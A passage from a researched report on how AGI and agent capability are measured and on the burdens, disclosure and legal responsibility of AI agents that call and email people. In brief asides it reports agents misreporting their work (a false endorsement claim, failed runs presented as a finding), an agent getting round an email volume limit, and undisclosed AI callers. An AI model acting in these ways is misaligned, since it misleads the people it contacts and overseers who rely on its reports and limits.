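Even an honest, unaided and repeatable success may not predict much about other tasks. Such predictions work better for people, because someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does better than average on others. An employer can therefore reasonably treat a law degree as a sign that the applicant can also write a letter and keep an appointment. AI models have a much stranger mix of strengths and weaknesses, which researchers often call "jagged".

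*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on the use of its agents inside the company. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the process of running a model after training. A person who did so well at the first kind of task would rarely do so badly at the second. The agents also completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

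These figures are consistent with OpenAI's announcement about the research intern, because its definition requires a system that *can* carry out certain tasks and does not specify how often. But an employer who read only the announcement might expect more than 46%.

Performance can also be uneven across very similar tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 was tested on software tasks that each took human experts between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. Repeating one errand 20 times could therefore produce a perfect score or a zero, depending on which errand the organisers chose, so 20 different errands would be a much better test.

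However, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and Epoch AI relies on this to combine many benchmarks into a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index, two more than Claude Fable 5.1, though Fable leads by three points in software engineering. A model's success at one task is therefore some reason to expect it to beat an older model at another. It is a much weaker reason to expect the model to do the second task as well as a person who can do the first.

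### How small errors add up

General capability is of limited use in an agent that often makes mistakes. If one failed step ruins an errand, an agent that completes each step with probability *p* finishes an *n*-step errand with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it finishes a 20-step errand only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

| Success rate per step | 7 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
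| 90% | 48% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 70% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 93% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

To complete a 20-step errand nine times out of ten, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.5% per step. An agent that looks nearly perfect in a short demonstration may therefore be unreliable over a week's work. Small improvements can also have large effects. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the chance of completing a 20-step errand.

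The calculation underestimates an agent that can correct itself. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and it completes all 20 steps 60% of the time. The calculation overestimates an agent that mistakes a failure for a success, because every later step then starts from something false. Claude Opus 4.1 made this kind of mistake when it told charities that Heifer International had endorsed its tool.

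### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known formal measure of how long a task an agent can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent runs.

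METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve gives the probability of success on a task of length *t* as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1. The agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 10 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, the 80% horizon is more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review.

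In November 2026, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the time horizon, the length of task models can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year. This is faster than most people expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January her median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

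The exact length of a time horizon is much less certain than the trend. In March, when Cotra wrote, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more allowance for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

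The same proportional increase in task length may not reflect the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with a fairly small improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took a much larger one.

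Models did worse on the new tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design AI evaluations for its research, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

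### Agents at work

Time horizons measured on work inside AI companies are much shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff gave to agents. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

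Part of this gap is probably real. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas an employee's request may depend on last week's conversation. However, an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of requests were impossible because of a missing file or a contradictory instruction, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection. His comparison also relies on converting scores from Epoch AI's index into METR horizons, which adds uncertainty.

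Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In the October 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Hong and colleagues stress that this is "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

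In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to rely on their first attempt at research, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

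Epoch's test has the same weakness that Newman saw in counting open software issues. Fable 5.1 became good enough at making basic charts that Epoch gave it part of that work and removed the task from the test. Some of the failures are surprisingly mundane. When a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his own job early in 2026, an agent moved part of an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack but handled the footnotes badly. He gave it a 10% chance of managing the whole job by the end of the year.

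### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other measures use paid work from many occupations. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations such as nursing, law and engineering. Experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December.

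The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, appeared a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture and video editing. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects.

These early scores are well out of date, but they came within about a month of each other and differed widely. GDPval suggested that AI was close to matching professionals, while the freelance test suggested that it could do one job in 40. GDPval gives the model the necessary background and asks for a single piece of work. The freelance projects are often longer and involve many kinds of file, so there are more ways to fail. A claim that AI can "do professional work" could be based on either test.

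How much a benchmark shows about general capability also depends on which occupations it covers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark, described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, covers 11 fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology. That selection is reasonable for deciding whether to pay for an expensive model, but it is less useful for judging general capability because it leaves out ordinary work such as government and real estate.

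| Measure | Who decides whether the work is good enough | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | Mostly a program, with people scoring some newer tasks | About a work week at 50% success (November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Epoch employees | No task up to the employee standard; best average 82% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | As good as a professional or better in 70.9% of comparisons (December 2025) |
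| Remote Labor Index | Graders standing in for the client | 2.5% of projects completed (October 2025) |

All four measures count failures, which a milestone usually leaves out. Researchers can also use them to compare two models fairly and detect partial progress. A model may fail the same milestone before and after its benchmark score rises from 40% to 80%.

But none of the four requires an agent to get a stranger to cooperate. An agent could score perfectly on all of them and still have an insurer hang up on it, or send a job seeker three emails a day. Milestones are also better at revealing problems that build up over weeks, such as Mona's repeated orders of gloves. MMM-Bench combines some advantages of each, because it gives several agents the same starting money and has them find real customers.

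### Scoring abilities instead of actions

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues would avoid milestones. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult at cognitive tasks. They took ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed, from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories.

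This approach can reveal a weakness that a milestone hides. An agent with no lasting memory may complete a month's accounts because its scaffold stores good notes, and an observer who saw only the finished accounts would not know about the missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions".

A system could score 90% on their total without any long-term memory, although few employers would keep a worker who couldn't remember the previous day. A reader of Hong and colleagues' post pointed out that GPT-5's score falls from 57% to about 24% under a scoring method that penalises uneven abilities. Separate tests also cannot show whether a system can combine its abilities, and finding that out is the main reason for setting a real task. The scores are more useful for explaining why an agent failed than for predicting whether it will succeed.

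### Potential or deployment

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind see more value in real tasks. Their paper *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates systems separately on how well they perform and how many kinds of tasks they cover. A "competent" AGI, for example, must do at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

They would measure what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Laws, customs and safety concerns can all delay the use of a capable system. If insurers stopped hanging up on Muse, its success rate would rise without any change in its abilities. Nilsson relaxed his employment test for much the same reason.

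Morris and colleagues also want tests to use tasks that people value, even if this makes the tests harder to score. The two principles can conflict. A controlled demonstration removes legal obstacles and the problem of people hanging up, but it also tends to remove the missing files and contradictory requests that a capable agent has to handle. The invoice test with 20 consenting firms is one compromise, since the firms have agreed to talk to an AI but nobody has tidied up their paperwork.

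### Is AGI a milestone at all?

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI would not suddenly transform the economy on reaching some threshold of capability. Businesses would still have to build products and reorganise their work, which could take decades. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. A company's announcement that it had reached AGI would therefore be of little help to an employer or a government deciding what to do next.

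This is a good argument against treating one impressive action as a turning point, but it has less force against modest milestones. A bakery would change its plans if agents could reliably collect invoices, whatever the agents were called. Kapoor himself has tested whether an agent could publish an iPhone app, and he told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations.

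The argument is weakest if AI can greatly speed up AI research, because progress might then accelerate before ordinary businesses reorganise. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study, also from November 2026, that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, governments have reason to watch the ability to do research as a threshold, even though it is much narrower than general capability.

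### OpenAI's claim

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. The newsletter's writers had early access, used the model on every practical task they could think of, and concluded that it was one of the first fully capable AI engineers. They also cited its score of 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

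Other results from the same model are harder to reconcile with the claim. OpenAI's launch post reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a formal benchmark of computer use, so it failed more than a quarter of the time at operating ordinary software. Epoch's staff would have sent back all of its work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its September report, used the phrase "jagged frontier" in its title and described where the company's coding agents remained uneven.

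The same month, Ethan Mollick took a middle position on a rival model, Claude Fable 5.2. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he gave it several informal tests, including starting a profitable business and doing original academic research, and called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". That term is close to a contradiction under the definition Hendrycks and colleagues use, which requires AGI to match an educated adult across all ten abilities. Brockman and his critics could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about AGI. They would have less to argue about if the claim were that GPT-6 Astra could do a particular employee's job for a month, with someone outside OpenAI checking the work.

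## What do AI calls and emails cost the people who receive them?

AI calls and emails mainly take up their recipients' time. An agent can write to thousands of people for a few dollars, but each of them has to read the message, decide whether it is genuine and perhaps answer it. A single message takes very little time, but the total can be large, and the sender has little reason to stop because other people spend most of that time.

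Calls that an agent makes to a business at a user's request are harder to judge. Some save the user a long wait and take no more of the business's time than a call from the user would.

### Twenty-five hours for $30

Suppose an agent sends 3,000 cold emails, slightly more than the seven agents sent in the second Bottleneck Labs trial. If each recipient spends 30 seconds on an email, together they lose 25 hours. Suppose also that each email costs one cent to send, one recipient in 1,000 buys something, each sale makes a $50 profit, and everyone's time is worth $20 an hour. The table compares the agent with a person who spends two minutes writing each email.

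| | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the sender | $30 | $2,000 (100 hours of work) |
| Profit from three sales | $150 | $150 |
| Sender's gain or loss | $120 gain | $1,850 loss |
| Value of the recipients' time | $500 | $500 |

The person would soon give up, but the agent's owner makes money and might reasonably send another 30,000 emails. The recipients lose as much time either way, but the effort of writing used to discourage people from sending such emails at all.

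The average is 30 seconds, but some recipients spend far more time than others. If 2,850 people delete the email after five seconds and the other 150 spend eight minutes checking whether the offer is real, the total is still about 24 hours, and those 150 people spend more than four-fifths of it.

Both people on a phone call normally spend the same amount of time on it. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) examined 11,627 sales calls that 79 people made for a large European telecommunications firm in one month. Only 5.5% succeeded. The failed calls took 517 hours of the salespeople's time, or about 48 minutes for every sale, and roughly as much from the people who didn't buy. The firm was paying its salespeople for those hours, so it had a reason to end hopeless calls. They could have dropped the most predictable failures after a minute without losing any sales. Somebody whose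 AI agent costs very little to run all day has much less reason to end a hopeless call.

Cheap AI conversations can also take up the time of people who want to hear from the sender. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four positions, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an interview with an AI. The 1,108 who completed it spent 30 to 40 minutes each, or roughly 650 hours in total. A company that had to pay people to conduct the interviews would probably have invited far fewer applicants. Inviting everyone may have given some people with unimpressive CVs a chance, so the extra time was not necessarily wasted.

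### More messages, and less reason to trust them

In *Laying it on thick* (May 2026), the novelist Robin Sloan reported a sharp increase in emails that connect the sender's new project to the recipient's work, often to obscure parts of it. He thinks they come from one kind of prompt, in which a user tells an AI to find 500 writers or video-makers who might promote the project, write each of them a customised email and send it from the user's own account.

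Sloan considers this worse than an ordinary mass mailing because the email dishonestly implies that somebody has read the recipient's work and thought about it. He also argues that such messages raise the "noise floor", which makes it harder for sincere people to write to strangers about their projects.

This second harm falls on people who never sent or received an AI email. According to Fenn (2026), in *[your book] here*, the science fiction writer John Scalzi can no longer be a guest at book clubs because he can't tell genuine invitations from AI-generated scams. Book clubs that send him genuine invitations therefore lose a guest. If one invitation in 200 were genuine and each took five minutes to check, he could spend almost 17 hours finding it. Writer Beware's *Production Companies, Literary Agents, Foreign Languages* reports that AI-driven scams have filled authors' inboxes for well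 over a year.

These are accounts from people who get an unusual amount of mail, and there is no good public count of the emails and calls that agents make. Public services do count complaints, and several have seen large increases:

- The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils, received 27,625 in 2025–26. Its newsletter *News from the Ombudsman* describes the 33% rise as the steepest in a decade.
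- The European Ombudsman received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, a rise of 54%, and said that AI chatbots were directing more people to it, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Inquiries rose by only 19%, so many of the extra complaints may have been ones that the office could not take up.
- Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend over three years.

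Rosenbaum thinks AI is probably part of the cause but calls the evidence circumstantial, since people may also have more to complain about. He cites an American study that found signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In most of these cases a person probably decided to complain and used a chatbot to write the letter, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that contact people on their own initiative.

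Some of the extra complaints come from people with a good case who would previously have given up, so the increase is not only a burden. But staff still have to read them. The law firm CMS points out in *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* that an organisation has the same duties when a complainant uses AI, even though it now has far more material to process.

The clearest evidence about phone calls comes from South Korea. Pickle, an app whose agent phones businesses and public offices for its users, gained 400,000 users in 40 days, according to the news report Edaily's *[단독] "식당 전화부터 KTX 예매까지 AI가 척척"…‘피클’ 40일 만에 40만명 돌풍* (2026). By 8 December it had more than a million users a week. Phone companies reported that agents sometimes repeated a question or kept asking unnecessary ones, which delayed other customers (Ahn, 2026, *고객님, AI세요?*).

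Some of the calls are deliberate harassment, which agents let people carry out without spending hours on the phone themselves. Kim (2026), in *AI전화로 공무원 괴롭히는 거 개꿀*, describes an anonymous post whose writer boasted of using an agent to take up five hours of an official's time in one day, with repeated calls asking about laws and regulations. Nobody has verified the boast. An official replied that three such callers could paralyse an office with three people at its counter.

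American evidence is thinner. Infinitus, which sells AI callers to healthcare companies, acknowledges in *Payors are blocking AI agent calls* that some health insurers refuse such calls and that badly made agents tie up phone lines for other callers, though it has a commercial reason to criticise its competitors. An executive at the software company Salesforce predicts that personal agents will increase call-centre traffic, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Salesforce says personal AI agents will add call center traffic* that he gave no survey or call figures to support this.

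### What happens when callers know it is an AI

Disclosure means telling the person contacted that they are dealing with an AI. The best-known experiment on its effects predates modern language models. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a highly structured sales call from either a machine or a person. The machine sold as well as proficient workers, and four times as well as inexperienced ones, when it did not identify itself. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced its sales by about 80%.

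The machine was equally competent whether or not customers knew it was a machine, so the difference came from what they believed about it. Those who knew were curt and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call.

More recent studies have found that people mind much less when the caller offers something they want. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran an experiment with 11,000 drivers on a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with freight. Telling drivers that the caller was a chatbot reduced their response rates by about 11%. Drivers were more likely to respond when the chatbot used filler words and interjections, which offset some of the drop.

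Job applicants were even more willing. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that had about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. The AI always identified itself at the start, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

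| Result | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later than those interviewed by a person. The two groups rated the experience about the same overall, though the AI interview was rated less natural. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI. About 5% of applicants interviewed by the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems.

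Every AI interviewer disclosed that it was an AI, so the experiment cannot show how applicants would have reacted without that disclosure. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that the experiment also covers only one firm and one kind of job. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm. The experiment is still good evidence that people will talk to an AI that identifies itself as one, at least when they are applying for a job.

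People are less cooperative when a caller wants something from them. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls about late loan repayments at a Chinese lender. An AI called some randomly chosen borrowers for the first five days, and then people took over. By the fifth day, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money from this group than from borrowers called only by people. Most of the gap closed within a month, but about 0.8 points remained a year later. Borrowers who had first heard from an AI were also slightly more likely to miss later payments.

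The lender's AI dates from around 2021, so a current model would probably hold a better conversation. But borrowers were no more likely to hang up on it in the first ten seconds than on a person. They were less likely to promise to pay, and less likely to keep the promises they made. The lender saved on wages but seems to have lost some goodwill. A company that relies on repeat customers has to consider that loss, unlike a stranger emailing a list of addresses.

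Companies that sell phone answering services have published conflicting results on how callers respond to an AI that identifies itself. ANI's *AI Customer Service* (2026) reports that Upfirst, which sells AI receptionists, examined more than 450,000 incoming calls and linked telling callers about the AI to fewer hang-ups. Answering Service Care, which promotes human receptionists, found that callers abandoned 4% of calls with people but up to nearly 25% with an AI that identified itself. Each company's findings favour what it sells. Neither result comes from an experiment, so the businesses that disclosed the AI may have differed in other ways.

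### The incentive to stay silent

Luo and colleagues' result gives sellers an obvious reason to hide that they are using a chatbot. Temple University's business school headlined its article about the study *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*. A company that discloses may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, so even a company that would rather be honest has a reason to wait for a rule that requires everyone to disclose.

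Some AI callers don't disclose that they are AI. In 2026 a radio host in Brisbane took a call from "Daniel", an AI property salesman, and needed several minutes to realise that it was not a person (ADM+S Centre, 2026, *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency*).

Blocking AI callers can strengthen the incentive to hide that a caller is AI. Park (2026) reports in *“AI 비서인데요”…모두의 AI 출시 전 등장한 에이전트 피클* that Pickle's agent introduced itself as an AI assistant when it called a Seoul restaurant. If a call centre hangs up on agents that do this, the only agents that reach the identity check will be those that don't disclose they are AI.

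The main argument for disclosing that a caller is an AI is that the person who answers is deciding how to spend their time and whom to trust. Someone who would have refused to talk to a machine has not really agreed to the conversation if they think the caller is a person. People who know they are talking to a machine may also want to ask for a human, withhold private details or check an important claim. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure made calls much shorter, which hurts the seller but saves time for everyone who would have said no anyway. Disclosing only at the end of the call protects sales but removes most of this benefit.

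Customers are allowed to prefer dealing with people, even if prejudice may have led some to turn down a good loan because an AI offered it. A seller can also win them over honestly. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field experiment on websites, the AI sales agents identified themselves as AI in the greeting and again if anyone asked, and auditors checked whether they had done so.

### What callers gain

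An agent can benefit its user a great deal. In *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, consumers told CBS News that agents were simplifying their lives and saving them money. If a user would have waited 40 minutes on hold to ask a five-minute question, an agent that asks it just as efficiently saves the user 45 minutes, while the company spends the same five minutes on the call.

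A company's costs rise if an agent takes longer on the phone than a person would, or makes calls that the user wouldn't have bothered to make. Suppose an oven-repair firm has 200 customers, and each customer's agent calls once a month for three minutes to check on an invoice. The firm then spends ten hours a month on these calls, even though each one is polite and reasonable.

An agent can make calls for someone who stammers, has lost their speech or becomes very anxious on the phone, and who may otherwise have to ask a relative to ring a bank or a benefits office. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (2026), Tom Loosemore, who advises organisations on their services, asks whether a call from an agent might count as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that Britain's Equality Act requires organisations to make so that disabled people can use their services. He also fears that people without such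 a need will misuse the Act to make organisations accept calls from their agents.

Rosenbaum notes that, judging by American experience, AI may also be particularly helpful to complainants who are less proficient in English. An agent can translate during a call, although a mistranslated medical or legal question could do more harm than a delayed one. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review, in *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), that constant availability was probably one of the main reasons applicants chose the AI interviewer. Someone who works during the day could interview in the evening.

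Using an agent can also count against its owner. An applicant's AI assistant called a Korean recruiter to check whether the applicant could change an interview time. The recruiter said this was possible, but thought the applicant should have made the effort to call personally (Kim, 2026, *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다*). Readers disagreed, and one suggested that the applicant might be good at using AI. The call succeeded, but it may have made a job offer less likely.

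### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What recipients gain | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each contact | Somebody considers whether the message is worth sending | Much of the agent's speed and independence |
| Opt-in lists | Agents contact only people who have agreed to it | Messages that people would have welcomed but never thought to sign up for |
| No cold outreach | Peace from strangers' agents | Useful first contacts, including a warning from a whistleblower |
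| Limits on volume | A cap on the harm from one sender | Large mailings that people would want, such as a safety warning |
| Businesses answer with their own AI | Staff spend less time on routine calls | Easy access to a person for callers who need one |
| Businesses refuse AI callers | Staff spend almost no time on them | Service for people who depend on an agent |

Requiring approval works partly because it takes some of the sender's time too. If the owner of the agent with 3,000 emails had to spend ten seconds approving each one, that would take more than eight hours, and most owners would send fewer. But approval only helps if the approver considers the recipient. AI Village's rule that a first contact must offer the recipient substantial value requires this, while a button for confirming that the details are correct doesn't. Approval also wouldn't have stopped the user who boasted of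 wasting an official's day, since he wanted the calls to happen.

An opt-in list or a ban on cold outreach would have prevented the thank-you email that Rob Pike received. Either would also have prevented Saul from asking Jeffrey Roberts for permission to mention its app on his forum, a request Roberts was happy to grant. A ban should exempt existing business relationships, in which case neither measure would affect the bakery's request for an invoice.

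Agents can easily avoid volume limits. Quinn bought a second email service when it reached the limit on its first. Many agents that each send very little can also flood people with messages, as happened with iLands, so a limit would have to count the messages each person receives as well as those each agent sends. A single platform can do this for its own agents, but separate companies would have to share information about whom their agents contact.

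Answering with AI is attractive because it directly reduces the imbalance. If a restaurant's AI can take a booking from a customer's AI, no one has to leave the kitchen. In *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (2026), Jason Rosenberg, a consultant who sells AI receptionists, tells small businesses to prepare for such calls. Public bodies are doing something similar with complaints. About 40 schools use an AI-assisted system to log and manage them, according to Local Government Lawyer. Staff still have to check any reply that matters, so answering with AI saves less time than it seems to.

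Using AI to answer calls causes problems for people who phone a business themselves. Corbeels (2026), in *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, uses a stroke patient's failed calls to an AI receptionist to argue that callers must always be able to reach a human. A business that installs an AI to handle calls from other people's agents could shut out the customers who most need help.

The simplest response is to refuse agents altogether, and some Korean organisations have come close to doing so. Nam (2026) reported in *AI agents bring convenience to consumers, headaches to businesses, government* that the Korea Consumer Agency will not give agents information about consumers' cases. The employment ministry's call centre lets staff hang up on an agent if the enquiry involves personal information.

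The country's phone companies have a more promising compromise. Their staff can answer an agent's general questions, such as what a tariff costs, but they call the account holder about any request that requires an identity check. This protects customers' information without turning away every agent. It doesn't work for customers who use an agent because they can't speak on the phone, so the companies would also need a way to confirm requests by text or app.

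## Who is responsible when an agent contacts someone?

An AI agent cannot pay a fine or appear in court, so a person or company has to answer for its calls and emails. That person or company is usually easy to identify if a user asked for the call, harder if the agent chose to make contact itself, and harder still if nobody can find out who runs the agent. Current rules handle the last two cases badly because legislators were mostly thinking of companies that use machines to contact large numbers of consumers.

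### Four parties who could answer

Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent to complete the month's accounts, and the agent phones an oven-repair firm about a missing invoice. Four parties had some part in the call:

| Party | What it controls | Why it might deny responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The request | The owner asked for accounts and did not mention calls |
| The operator, who deployed the agent | Standing instructions, accounts, permissions and logs | It did not foresee this call |
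| The model's developer | Training and built-in limits | It did not set the goal and may not know the agent exists |
| The phone or email service | The line, and the power to cut it off | It carries messages without choosing them |

One party often has several of these roles. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop is both user and operator. When Gemini calls a restaurant, Google is both operator and developer.

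A company can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. The chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a grieving customer wrong advice about fares, and in 2024 the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

With delegated contact, the user has chosen whom to contact and why. The US telephone regulator made a similar distinction in 2015, in a ruling on apps that sent text messages. It treated TextMe's users as the senders because the app sent invitations only after they had chosen which friends to invite and pressed a button. It treated Glide's maker as the sender because the app automatically texted everyone in a user's contacts.

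By this reasoning, a user who approves a call by Grok Bot is the caller. Contact that an agent initiates itself fits neither example well. Glide's programmers had decided that the app would text every contact, but nobody decided that Claude Opus 4.5 would write to Rob Pike. Its message resulted from Anthropic's training, the organisers' goal and the model's own search for famous programmers.

The operator usually holds the instructions and logs that would help to divide the blame, and may have good reason not to release them.

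### US rules on calls

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), by the law firm Wiley, explains that calls using these voices remain legal but must meet the Act's restrictions on artificial and prerecorded voices. The FCC therefore overstated its ruling when it announced in a press release headline that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal.

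The main restriction is consent, which depends on the purpose of the call and the kind of number:

| Call with an AI voice | Consent required |
|---|---|
| Sales call to a mobile or home number | Written, in advance |
| Other call to a mobile number | In advance, but not necessarily written |
| Other call to a home landline | In advance, with some exemptions |
| Call to an ordinary business landline | None under this rule |

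Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) quotes the provisions on home and mobile numbers, which contain exceptions for emergencies. A mobile number keeps this protection when its owner uses it for business, so a plumber who works from a mobile has more protection than a restaurant with a landline.

The restrictions also apply if a live person controls the artificial voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024). They would not apply to contractors speaking in their own voices, like the ones Meta used for Muse.

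The FCC's rules also require a call with an artificial voice to begin with the name of the person or business responsible for it, and to give a phone number, but they don't require the caller to say it is an AI. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. However, the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a judge could disagree with the 2024 ruling.

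### US rules on email and bots

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 covers email whose main purpose is to advertise a product or service, including email to businesses. Senders don't need consent. They must:

- give accurate sender details and an honest subject line;
- make clear that the message is an advertisement;
- include a valid postal address; and
- offer a way to opt out, and stop within ten business days of a request.

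Each email that breaks these rules can cost the sender more than $50,000. Both the company that sent the message and the company whose product it promotes can be liable, but a service that merely carries the message is not. The Federal Trade Commission, other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce the Act, but an ordinary recipient can't sue under it.

Several states have laws about bots that pass as people. California's, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or app, so it probably doesn't cover a phone call and may not cover a private email. Utah generally requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so if the consumer clearly asks, and members of some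 licensed professions must say so without being asked in high-risk situations. Maine requires a business to tell consumers they are dealing with a machine if they might otherwise think it was a person.

These laws are designed for cases where a company's chatbot talks to a customer, and are much less useful when a customer has an AI talk to a restaurant's staff.

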